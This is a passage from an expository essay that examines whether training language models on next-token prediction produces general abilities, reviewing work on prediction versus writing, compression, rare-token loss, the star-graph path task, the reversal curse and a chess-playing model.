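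This assumes that a model trained on text by actual people can extrapolate well to the imaginary person. The loss scores only predictions of text that actual people wrote, and there is no text by the imaginary person to correct a bad extrapolation. A model might learn a great deal about ordinary people and still predict poorly what a much wiser person would write. Sutskever himself expected such extrapolation to work to "a pretty decent degree" but not indefinitely.

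*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book about AI risk, gives a similar example. A transcript records a student's question to a physics professor and the professor's answer, but not the professor's silent thinking in between. To predict a new answer the first time it appears, a model would have to predict how the professor understood the question, what they know and how they applied that knowledge. The page concludes that a model able to do this must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

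The conclusion is reasonable if the model predicts the whole answer. But most tokens in a physicist's answer are ordinary English or standard terminology, which a model can predict without following the physics. Only a few tokens may depend on the reasoning, like the name in the detective novel. A claim that a model predicts text well should therefore specify which tokens it predicts well.

### When predicting is harder than writing

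In an April 2023 post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, argued that predicting what a particular person will write can be much harder than writing something similar. He was answering the common objection that a system trained to imitate human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it.

One of his examples uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of fixed length. A computer can work out the hash of a phrase almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to get from a secure hash back to the phrase. Suppose a web page lists hashes, each followed by the phrase that produced it. The page's writer only had to choose each phrase, compute its hash and put the hash first. A predictor has to work out the phrase from the hash, which means breaking the hash function.

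The order of text can greatly affect the loss of a predictor with limited computing power. Suppose an author picks phrases at random from a known list of 2¹⁰⁰, far too many to try one by one, and pairs each with its SHA-256 hash, a 256-bit string that is easy to compute from the phrase. By the chain rule, a predictor with unlimited computing power would lose 100 bits on each pair in either order, because the phrase determines the hash. A predictor that can compute hashes but not reverse them would also lose 100 bits if the phrase came first. If the hash came first, it would lose 256 bits on the hash, which it couldn't tell from random bits, and another 100 on the phrase, for a total of 356.

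Yudkowsky's other examples are less artificial. A scientific paper reports the results of an experiment, and a news story reports an event that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. Writers may spend days on a passage that a model has to predict as it goes along. People also make mistakes, and predicting which mistake someone will make is different from being prone to it, just as an actress can know a man well enough to reproduce his errors on stage without sharing them.

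Yudkowsky went on to call it a "naked mathematical truth" that the task developers train these models on is harder than being a human. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* agreed that human ability doesn't set a limit but rejected this comparison. The commenter argued that brains also make predictions, about what the senses will report, and that doing this perfectly would also require understanding everything there is to understand about the world. On this view, the difficulty of a task depends on the level of performance required. People do well enough at being human but would fail to predict text at GPT-4's level, while GPT-4 can predict text at that level but would fail at being human. Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant that being an actual human is not enough to solve the predictor's task, and that he was arguing against the claim that a system can't surpass the text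 it learns from.

The reader seems right about the comparison, and Yudkowsky seems right about the limit. The loss still rewards improvement once a model is as capable as the people who wrote the text. The reader also pointed out that what a loss function rewards may tell us little about what a system will learn, just as wanting to predict lottery numbers doesn't enable anyone to do it. In the hash example, a model that can't reverse hashes will achieve its lowest loss by treating their characters as random, and will learn nothing about reversing them.

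### How well people predict the next token

If predicting text requires the abilities of the people who wrote it, we might expect people to be good at it. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* with a modern version of Shannon's guessing game. Sixty players read passages from web pages and guessed one token at a time, seeing the right token after each guess. They made 18,530 guesses.

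They were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data, and even GPT-Neo-125M, a model with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's weights, beat every player. Practice made little difference, as seven people who each guessed more than 500 tokens scored between 26% and 32%. (Shannon's subject did far better, naming 80 letters out of 100, but the later letters of a word are often obvious, whereas a player who guesses tokens usually has to guess a whole word.)

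Players may have lost points because they weren't used to the way the software splits text. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap was considerably smaller. They couldn't tell whether this was because the splitting had confused people or because the remaining words were easier for people, such as common words instead of rare names.

Guessing the single most likely token is also not quite what language models learn to do, since the loss depends on probabilities. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities for every token, so Shlegeris and colleagues ran a second experiment with 54 people. Each participant saw a passage and two candidates for the next token, one real and one that GPT-2's smallest version had generated, and judged how likely each was to be the real one. In principle, such comparisons are enough to recover a probability. If y is the real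 token, c is the context and r(x, y | c) is how many times as likely as y a person considers token x, then the person's probability for y is

h(y | c) = 1 / Σ r(x, y | c)

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary, including y itself. If someone considers all the other tokens together three times as likely as y, the sum is 4 and the probability is 0.25. The researchers estimated the sum from a small sample of tokens.

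People did worse than the smallest GPT-2 by this measure too. The estimate is rough because it relies on only 120 passages, some players found the scoring confusing, and part of the gap probably comes from people being bad at giving accurate probabilities.

These results are surprising because people wrote much more coherent text than GPT-2 did. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer only needs to find one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to give suitable probabilities to all of them. Web text also mentions more names and facts than any one person could remember. Bachmann and Nagarajan raise the same point as a possible confounder, and add that a model could beat people at next-token prediction and still be bad at planning.

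The experiment supports Yudkowsky's claim that predicting and writing are different skills. It also makes general ability harder to infer from good prediction. GPT-Neo-125M predicted web text better than every player, but it could not have given reliable legal advice. A small advantage on many easy tokens can outweigh complete failure on the few that require reasoning, so a model can predict better than a person on average without having the person's abilities.

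### Prediction as compression

Another argument that next-token prediction is general comes from data compression, which means storing a file in fewer bits. Compression is lossless if we can recover the original exactly. A method called arithmetic coding turns a good predictor into a good lossless compressor.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain how it works in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. The program starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual token, divides that part among the possible tokens after it, and so on. Take the continuation "Paris, which", whose three tokens had probabilities of 0.8, 0.25 and 0.1. Suppose each comes first in the agreed order. "Paris" leaves the interval from 0 to 0.8, the comma leaves 0 to 0.2, and "which" leaves 0 to 0.02.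 Any number in that last interval identifies the text. Six binary zeros are enough to specify one, because every binary fraction that starts with six zeros is below 1/64, or about 0.016. A second program with the same model can repeat the divisions to recover the tokens.

The total loss on those three tokens was 5.64 bits, and the compressed version took six bits. For text of any length, the compressed length is within about two bits of the total loss, so training a model to lower its loss is the same as training it to compress text.

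People proposed compression as a measure of intelligence long before today's models. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces the link from Shannon's 1948 work to Mahoney's 1999 proposal of text compression as an intelligence test and the 2006 Hutter Prize, a competition to compress part of Wikipedia. These proposals are based on the idea that shortening a file requires finding regularities in it, and that the deeper regularities in human text come from the world and from how people think. Sutskever used the same idea in the interview with Patel, when he said that compressing the statistics of text requires understanding what in the world creates them.

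For one idealised predictor, we can prove a result of this kind. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that combines the predictions of every possible prediction program and gives more weight to shorter ones. If q is a program that is ℓ(q) bits long, its weight is 2 to the power of −ℓ(q). The combined probability of a text x, written S(x), can't be smaller than the contribution from q alone, so

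−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

The total loss of Solomonoff's predictor exceeds that of any other program by at most the length of that program in bits. Suppose a program of 8 million bits predicts text using good routines for translation and arithmetic. Over a trillion tokens, the loss of Solomonoff's predictor is at most 0.000008 bits per token higher than that program's, although the predictor's definition doesn't mention translation or arithmetic. In this sense, pure prediction is as general as any computer program. But no computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, and nothing guarantees that training a neural network will produce something similar.

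Delétang and colleagues tested how well language models compress different kinds of data. They used Chinchilla 70B, a model with 70 billion weights that Google DeepMind had trained mainly on text. They compared it with standard compression programs on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia pages, small greyscale pieces of photographs, recorded speech and random data. The figures are the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

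| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general-purpose) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 100.0 |
| PNG (for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 100.0 |
| FLAC (for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 107.8 |
| Small model trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 |

Chinchilla compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC, although PNG was designed for images and FLAC for audio. (The paper's abstract gives even lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech.) Delétang and colleagues attribute Chinchilla's performance to in-context learning, in which the model learns the patterns of an image or recording from the part it has already seen. They think it possible but unlikely that the training text included some images or recordings encoded as text.

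The small model had the same objective as Chinchilla, but when it was used to compress images and speech, it more than doubled their size. So next-token prediction is not enough to produce a general compressor.

These figures also leave out the size of the model, which a second program would need to decompress the file. Chinchilla's weights take up about 140 gigabytes. If we count them, the compressed Wikipedia pages are 140 times as large as the originals, and much larger than gzip's version. This matters for the argument that compression requires finding deep regularities, because a very large model might store a lot of its training text instead. It matters less for images and speech, where Chinchilla had little or no training data to store.

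A compressor can also be used as a predictor. Delétang and colleagues turned gzip into one by giving a higher probability to continuations that gzip could store in fewer bits. When they used it to complete the right half of a photograph, its output was much noisier than Chinchilla's, though neither was coherent. So gzip is also a next-token predictor, but no one considers it a general intelligence. Any breadth a language model has must depend on how well it predicts and on what it has learned.

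*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) considers a related objection, that a program can make a .zip file without understanding the text. The paper replies that even ordinary compression is sensitive to some structure in the data, but compression alone doesn't determine which structure a system has grasped. It compares the astronomer Tycho Brahe with a stenographer. Both compress something, but they gain different predictive power from it, and only Brahe's compression makes the heavens easier to understand. By the same reasoning, a low loss shows that a model has found some regularities in text, but not whether they concern spelling or physics.

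### Do better compressors do better on tasks?

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, looked for a link between compression and performance on tasks. They measured how many bits per character 31 publicly available models needed to compress web pages, computer code and mathematics papers chosen to be too recent for the models' training data. They then compared these figures with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, coding and mathematics.

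The correlation was −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each area. A correlation of −1 would mean that scores rise in a straight line as the number of bits falls. A straight line predicted a model's average score to within about three percentage points. The models came from different organisations and varied in design and training data, so the pattern wasn't just the result of one family of models getting larger.

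The correlation was considerably weaker when the text didn't match the task, for example when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with the compression of ordinary web pages. For mathematics problems that models solved by writing programs, compression of a mixture of code and mathematics papers fit the scores better than compression of either alone. These results are easier to explain if a model learns many separate skills from text, each of which helps with some texts more than others, than if compression measures a single general ability.

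The researchers tested only base models that were already fairly capable. They also left the three Qwen models, made by Alibaba, out of the mathematics comparison. These models scored higher than their compression predicted, and their training data seemed to include some of the benchmark problems. Excluding them was reasonable, but their scores show that developers can raise a benchmark score without a matching improvement in compression.

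In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) later found a less tidy relationship. When they repeated the coding comparison with newer models and the same three Python benchmarks, they found no clear correlation. They suspected that the benchmarks were too limited and that many wrong answers were just formatting errors. So they gave each model a little extra training on how to present its answers, then tested it in several programming languages on writing, repairing and explaining code and on predicting what code does.

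With these changes, the correlation returned at −0.956, but it was now between bits per character and the logarithm of the score. On this curve, reducing the bits by a given amount always multiplies the score by the same factor, so a model that already compresses well gains more points from the same improvement. Xuyang and colleagues think the earlier straight line was a small section of this curve. They chose the tests and extra training after the simple comparison had failed, so the new curve needs to be confirmed on models they didn't use.

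Both papers compare models that differ in many ways at once. More computing power and better data tend to produce models that both compress better and score higher, so the correlation doesn't prove that one causes the other. But it counts against the idea that predicting text is unrelated to performing tasks. When Xuyang and colleagues looked at repair, explanation and the other coding tasks separately, the fit was clearly worse than for the combined score, so two models can compress code equally well and still differ in which of these tasks they can do.

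## Does accurate prediction guarantee that the tasks have been learned?

The multitask argument applies to a model with the lowest possible loss, which no actual model reaches. As in the detective novel, a model can have a low average loss and still fail on the few tokens that depend on a particular skill. So we need to know how low the loss must be before we can infer anything about that skill, and whether training is likely to reach that level.

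### How much a rare skill lowers the loss

Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard problem, such as the result of a long calculation. If a model learns to solve these problems and raises the answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.9, its loss on the answer falls by 3.17 bits, which lowers its average loss over all 10,000 tokens by about 0.0003 bits per token. If the average loss is 3 bits per token, a 1% improvement from guessing spelling, style and common phrases slightly better lowers it by 0.03 bits, nearly 100 times as much.

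The average alone therefore doesn't show whether the model has learned to solve the problems. But rare tokens still affect training. If one token in 10,000 is an answer, a trillion tokens of text contain 100 million answers, and each shifts the weights a little towards a solution.

We can work out how low the loss would have to be to guarantee the skill. Call the gap between a model's expected loss and a perfect predictor's its excess loss. The excess can't be negative at any position, because the true probabilities always give the lowest expected loss. If hard answers make up a fraction f of all tokens, then

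excess loss per hard answer ≤ average excess loss per token / f

If hard answers make up 1 in 10,000 tokens, we can be sure that the model is within 1 bit of perfect on them only if its average loss is within 0.0001 bits per token of the text's entropy. Nobody can check this for ordinary text, because we would need to know the entropy to about the same precision. Shannon's estimates for English differed by more than half a bit per letter.

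### Do the hard tokens come last?

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, gave an influential reply to this worry in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). A model first learns which letters and words are common, then grammar, then topic and style. After these easy gains, it can lower its loss further only by improving on tokens that depend on skills such as logic, causal reasoning and keeping track of facts. On this view, the last fraction of a bit of loss is the most valuable. Interconnects' *metaphors for what scaling may solve* similarly argues that developers work harder and harder for small reductions in loss, but the last few tokens a model gets wrong can decide whether it solves a hard problem.

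The inequality above shows that the reply is right about the limit. Some evidence also suggests that models learn tokens in a consistent order. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) followed the training of Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion weights. When models of different sizes had the same average loss, a similar subset of tokens was improving most, while the loss on the others stagnated or rose before falling. Within a family of models like this one, the average loss therefore gives some information about which tokens a model has learned.

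Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose a simple explanation for how loss falls as models grow. They treat a network's knowledge and skills as separate chunks, which it learns in order of how often they are needed to predict the text. For example, suppose the kth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k², and each use saves the same number of bits. After the model has learned n skills, the remaining avoidable loss is roughly proportional to 1/n, so the model has to double its number of skills to halve that loss. This fits Branwen's claim that small late reductions in loss can represent a great deal of learning.

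But this model orders skills by how common they are, regardless of depth. A token may be hard to predict because it requires reasoning or because it is an obscure fact, such as the name of a village's mayor. Memorizing such names also lowers the loss, so the last fraction of a bit of improvement could come largely from trivia. The proportion depends on the training text.

Branwen's reply also assumes that training can reach the next skill. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that improvement continues only if the data happen to contain a nearly continuous curriculum of harder and rarer features. If the next feature is too complex, a model gets no meaningful signal from it. Even when the signal is there, many training procedures fail to use it.

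### What a theorem can guarantee

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove a result that applies even to imperfect predictors. It concerns distinguishers, which are programs that read a text and its next k tokens and output 0 or 1. For example, a distinguisher might output 1 whenever the k tokens contain an arithmetic mistake. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 for the model's continuations and for the real ones, averaged over every position in a document. They prove that minimizing next-token loss can produce a model against which no distinguisher below a chosen size has an advantage greater than ε, a small number chosen beforehand.

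The proof turns any successful distinguisher into a better model. If a distinguisher has an advantage of α, we can lower the model's probability for the continuations that the distinguisher flags. Cao and Vempala show that this reduces the loss per token by at least α²/4k and makes the network only modestly larger.

If the best possible model of one size has a loss less than ε²/4k above that of the best possible model of the next size up, no distinguisher has an advantage above ε against the smaller model. If one did, building it into the smaller model would produce a model of the larger size with a lower loss than the best possible, which is a contradiction. Since the loss can't fall below zero, only a limited number of steps up in size can lower it by ε²/4k or more. So if a size is picked at random from a long enough list, then with probability at least 0.9 no distinguisher has an advantage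 above ε against the best model of that size, and nobody needs to know what the distinguishers are to pick it.

This is a strong result, because checking an answer is often much easier than producing one. If the training text consists of calculations that a small network can check, the trained model's calculations must be correct almost as often as those in the text, for outputs of up to k tokens. The model's size needs to grow only polynomially with k, 1/ε and the size of the distinguishers, and it doesn't depend on the length of the document.

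The theorem covers recurrent neural networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. Most current language models are transformers, which can access all the earlier tokens directly. The theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest loss available at a given size, which ordinary training methods don't guarantee. Cao and Vempala leave open how much training text a model would need.

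They also leave open how long the network must run. In their construction, the number of steps can grow exponentially with k, and they think this is unavoidable for some texts. One of their examples is the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". As with Yudkowsky's list of hashes, the text is easier to write than to predict, because the writer can multiply primes but the model has to factor their product.

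The rare-token problem also applies here, because a distinguisher's advantage is an average over positions. If hard problems occur at one position in 10,000, a distinguisher that flags only wrong answers to them has an advantage of at most 0.0001, even against a model that gets every one wrong. To rule out such a model, we would have to set ε below 0.0001. The bound on the network's size contains the factor 1/ε⁴, which would then exceed 10¹⁶. The theorem is therefore much more informative about properties that matter throughout a text, such as grammar, than about skills that are rarely needed.

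### A simple task that training can miss

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task on which training does not find the lowest loss, even though the solution is simple. The task uses a star-shaped graph, with several arms of equal length leading out from a central node. Each node is labelled with a number. The prompt lists every connection in random order, then gives the centre and the far end of one arm, and the model has to write out the path between them.

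Suppose there are two arms, 12→40→17→22 and 12→5→31→8. The prompt lists the six connections in a jumbled order and asks for the path from 12 to 22. The correct answer is 12, 40, 17, 22. The only choice comes after 12, which leads to both 40 and 5. The easiest way to choose is to work backwards from 22, which follows 17, which follows 40.

Teacher forcing lets the model avoid doing this. When the model learns to predict 17, the correct 40 is already in its input, so it only needs to find the connection that starts with 40 and copy the other end. The same trick works for every later node. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its coach's involuntary cues. The trick fails only for the first node after the centre, because more than one connection starts there.

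That leaves a single token in each example from which to learn the backward search. The search takes several lookups in a row, and one wrong lookup ruins the answer. Suppose the model has ten candidate operations for each of four steps. There are 10,000 combinations, and a combination with three correct steps does no better than one with none. Training works by small improvements, so it has nothing to follow. (Bachmann and Nagarajan list some exceptions, such as very short arms or a model that has already learned a similar task step by step.)

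They trained three models on 200,000 examples for each shape of graph: a large version of GPT-2, a small transformer trained from scratch, and Mamba, a network with a different design. The models almost always fit the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than choosing an arm at random. The table gives the large GPT-2's accuracy in percent, both with this training and under two changes to it. The number of nodes per arm includes the centre.

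| Arms | Nodes per arm | Standard training | Correct path hidden during training | Path written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

Two further tests support the explanation. When Bachmann and Nagarajan placed a trained model on a random arm, it nearly always followed that arm to the end, whether or not the arm led to the goal. They also trained GPT-2 to predict only the first node after the centre, and it still did no better than chance. So the trick removes the help that the rest of the path could have given in learning the first node, but doesn't otherwise interfere with learning it.

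The average loss can be very low despite this failure. A model that always splits its probability evenly between two arms of 20 nodes has a loss of 1 bit on the first token and zero on the other 19. Its loss averages only 0.05 bits per token of the answer, but it gets half the paths wrong.

The chain rule guarantees that a perfect next-token predictor for this task exists, and the models easily learned the same paths in reverse. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) therefore attributes the failure to optimization under the next-token objective, and notes that it persists even with plenty of data. The idealized multitask argument depends on training finding the minimum, which it does not do here.

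### What repairs the failure

Writing the path backwards works because each node then has only one possible successor, so the model never has to choose. But someone has to know in advance which order will help, and most text doesn't come with a helpful order.

The other change in the table, which Bachmann and Nagarajan call teacherless training, replaces the correct path in the model's input with dummy tokens. The model has to predict the whole path from the graph alone, so it has nothing to copy. On graphs with five arms of five nodes, GPT-2 learned the later nodes before the earlier ones, which suggests it discovered the backward search on its own. But on some larger graphs, this training was too hard for the model, and accuracy fell to zero.

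A less drastic change is to train the model to predict a few upcoming tokens at once. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with small transformers on graphs with two arms of five nodes. With half a million training examples, models trained to predict two tokens ahead solved every test graph, while models trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50% accuracy. Both kinds of model wrote their answers one token at a time.

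To see why this helps, they analysed a two-layer network on paths of three nodes. From the centre of such a graph, the token two places ahead is the goal, which is given in the prompt. Learning to predict it trains the first layer to attend to the goal, and the second layer can then learn to trace the connection back to the middle node. Next-token training provides no separate signal for the first step.

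Huang and colleagues also tried a task in which the path branches at every node, so copying the next connection no longer works. Next-token training began to succeed on this task as the models or the training data grew, although predicting several tokens usually remained better. On logic puzzles that require finding values to satisfy a formula, accuracy rose from 10% with next-token training to 87% when models learned to predict seven tokens. On Countdown, where models combine numbers to reach a target, it rose only from 60% to 65%.

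Several other objectives also work on the star graph, but not always reliably. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), a model solved graphs with five arms of five nodes when it also learned the order in which later tokens appear. Models that predicted four tokens failed on these graphs. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) tested diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens in any order. They could reach nearly perfect accuracy, but some runs stagnated while others with the same settings succeeded.

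*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that several methods of predicting further ahead made a model worse at predicting the next token. Developers who chose among those models by next-token loss alone would have picked the ones with less training in predicting further ahead.

Next-token training can learn the star graph task when the prompt presents the graph differently. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure and then changed the prompt. When the prompt put the question before the graph and kept each arm's connections together, a small transformer learned the task in all 11 runs for each number of arms from two to five. It never learned the task when the connections were in random order.

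In a second paper, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), Frydenlund found ways for a model to learn the task even with the connections in random order. Some hid or replaced part of the correct path during training. Others kept the full path but varied the examples, by mixing arms of different lengths or by naming a node partway along the arm instead of its end. Frydenlund argues that all of these methods create easier versions of the problem. For example, if the named node is only two steps from the centre, the model needs just one backward lookup. Once it has learned one lookup, it can go on to learn two, a gradual progression that the original task doesn't allow.

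Frydenlund concludes that the failure is fragile and probably won't affect complex tasks much. The experiments support the claim about fragility better than the one about complex tasks, because the graphs had at most five arms and 15 nodes per arm, and every method became less successful as they grew. But ordinary text has an advantage over the original task because it contains easy and hard versions of many skills, such as the two-digit sums and long calculations in a textbook.

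The concern is more serious when text shows only the finished product of a skill. Bachmann and Nagarajan give the example of a story in which a friend betrays the hero, then turns out to have been a double agent. The author had to plan the explanation before writing the betrayal. A model trained with teacher forcing sees the betrayal first and can use it to predict the explanation, so it may learn to produce arbitrary twists and justify them afterwards. Bachmann and Nagarajan didn't test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

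### Tasks without a single right answer

Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, extended the argument to tasks that loosely resemble creative work. They compared one of these tasks to the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Whoever made up the riddle had to think of the punchline before the question.

In their version, each parent in a hidden graph has many children. Each training example consists of two children followed by their shared parent, and the model has to produce new examples of the same kind. The researchers measured the fraction of its outputs that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data.

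A good method is to choose a parent first and then pick two of its children. With 10 parents and 100 children each, this requires learning about 1,000 parent-child links. But under teacher forcing, the model has both children as input when it predicts the parent, so it learns to look up their shared parent. It then has to learn separately which children go together, and there are about 100,000 ordered pairs of siblings. Next-token training can still work, but it needs far more data.

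Nagarajan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion weights, on four such tasks. Adding teacherless training to the objective raised the score nearly fivefold on the two tasks that involved finding connections in a hidden graph. The standard models lost points mainly by repeating their training examples. A transformer with 86 million weights benefited much less or not at all, although a diffusion model of similar size did well.

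This is weaker evidence against next-token prediction than the star graph, because the researchers expect the gap to shrink as the training data grow. In news summarization, larger models with the extra training wrote only slightly more varied summaries of the same quality, and not on every dataset. The researchers did not test models that reason in writing before answering. Writing out a plan might help, but they doubt it is an efficient way to search a very large number of possible ideas.

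### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent critic of language models, has argued that long answers are hopeless because errors accumulate. If each token had an independent 1% chance of error, only about 0.004% of 1,000-token answers would be free of errors. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that this argument concerns generation, not training, which leaves open whether generation is that fragile.

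The probability of an answer with no errors is

(1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

where each e is the chance of an error on that token if everything before it is right. For any one problem, this formula is always correct. The mistake is to assume that every e equals the model's average error rate on every problem.

Suppose a model makes no errors on nine problems out of ten, but on the tenth it has a 10% chance of error on each token. Its average error rate is 1%, the same as in LeCun's calculation, yet it gives a perfect 1,000-token answer to 90% of the problems. At the same average rate, errors spoil far fewer answers when they cluster in a few difficult problems than when they are spread evenly.

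Errors also cluster at particular tokens. In the star-graph task, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave a small model the correct first node and let it write the rest of the path alone. Its accuracy barely fell even when the path was 40 nodes long, so almost all of the difficulty was in the first node. In ordinary prose, many tokens are acceptable at most points, so an unexpected word is often not an error.

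Finally, the calculation treats every error as permanent. Suppose an answer takes 100 steps and the model has a 1% chance of error at each. It will make no errors 37% of the time, but if it corrects 95% of its errors, the final answer will be right about 95% of the time. A model may also build on a wrong result, making further errors more likely. So the calculation doesn't set a fixed limit on the length of a correct answer, but it does show that long tasks require either very low error rates at the steps that matter or a good way of catching mistakes.

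Cao and Vempala present their theorem as a partial answer to this problem, because the size of their network doesn't depend on the document's length. But their test starts each continuation from genuine text and covers only the next k tokens, so it doesn't rule out errors that build up over a longer stretch.

### Probable and improbable answers

Even when a model has learned a task, it may perform it better when the answer looks like ordinary text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the task, the input or the correct output is common in text, even on tasks where probability shouldn't matter.

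The best-known experiment in "Embers of Autoregression" uses a simple cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "png". Decoding requires the same steps whatever the message. But GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a probable sentence, and only 13% when it was an improbable one. It also did much better with a shift of 13, which is common on the internet, than with a shift of two.

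A perfect decoder would not show this difference, because only one answer fits the coded message. The difference appears when decoding is uncertain. Suppose a model's decoding favours the correct word over another by 20 to 1, but the other word is 100 times as common in that kind of sentence. If the model combines these odds correctly, it will favour the wrong word by 5 to 1. When the correct word is also the common one, the same uncertain decoding gives the right answer.

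A model with this weakness will have a low loss on most text, since probable sentences are what it usually has to predict. The weakness becomes obvious only when someone tests the skill on improbable answers. This limits what we can conclude from a model's success with familiar examples, but it doesn't mean the model has only memorized them. GPT-4's 13% is poor, but far better than guessing whole sentences would achieve.

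In a 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, and it tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable. Both models are now old, so these figures don't measure how well current systems decode ciphers, but they show that training for reasoning can greatly reduce the effect without removing it.

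How common a task is in the training data can't fully explain what models fail to learn. Bachmann and Nagarajan, discussing McCoy and colleagues' argument, point out that their own star-graph models failed even after training on a great many examples of the exact task they were tested on.

### Facts learned in one direction

A model can reach the lowest possible loss on its training text and still fail at some tasks. Training on the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" rewards a model for predicting the mother from the son but not the son from the mother, although a person who understood the sentence could do both.

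Berglund and colleagues named this problem in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. This alone is weak evidence, because the web contains many more pages that start from the celebrity. So they also trained models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, models that had seen the fact only in that order were no more likely to produce Hawthorne's name than a random name.

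The problem concerns what models store in their weights more than how they reason. If a prompt contains the sentence about Hawthorne, a capable model can easily say who composed the piece. *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning* (Lampinen et al., 2025) found that models generally handled reversals better when the facts were in the prompt than when the models had learned them through further training. However, further training sometimes did generalize to reversals that were part of a larger body of knowledge.

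They also found a partial remedy, which was to have a model draw inferences from the facts in its prompt and add those inferences to the training data. This changes only the training text and keeps the next-token objective. A model that has learned "Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*" also needs to be trained on the reverse, "*Abyssal Melodies* was composed by Hawthorne," and its developers can have the model write that sentence.

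## Does the breadth come from the objective or from the data?

Adding reversed sentences to the training text gives a model an ability it would otherwise lack, without changing the objective. So some of what a language model can do must come from its data. To find out how much, we can vary the data alone, then the objective alone.

### The same objective on narrow data

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small GPT-style models on nothing but the text of 16 million chess games from the website Lichess, written in standard notation ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" and so on). Each token was one of the 32 characters that the notation needs. Karvonen trained the models only to predict the next character and did not give them the rules of chess.

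The larger model, with 50 million weights, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It won 64% of its games against the chess program Stockfish at the program's weakest setting, rated roughly 1300. In a sample of 100 games, every one had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the model wasn't copying games.

Karvonen tested the model only on chess, but it clearly can't do much else. Chess notation doesn't use letters such as "i", "s" and "t", so the model can't even write most English words. Othello-GPT, an earlier model trained on the moves of another board game, is similarly limited.

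The data also limited how well the model played chess. When each game began with 20 random moves, its win rate fell from 70% to 17%. Karvonen suggests that the model inferred weak players from the strange positions and so predicted weak moves. When he adjusted the model's internal activity in a direction associated with strong players, the win rate rose to 43%. The model could therefore play better than it did, but it was trained to predict the moves people would make rather than to win.

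The chess model is a counterexample to the claim that next-token prediction produces a general system regardless of the text it is trained on. We can't tell from it how varied the text has to be to produce one.

### How many tasks are enough?

Web pages differ from chess games in too many ways for a clean comparison. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, therefore chose a setting in which they could count the tasks. Each task was a hidden rule for turning eight numbers into one:

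y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise

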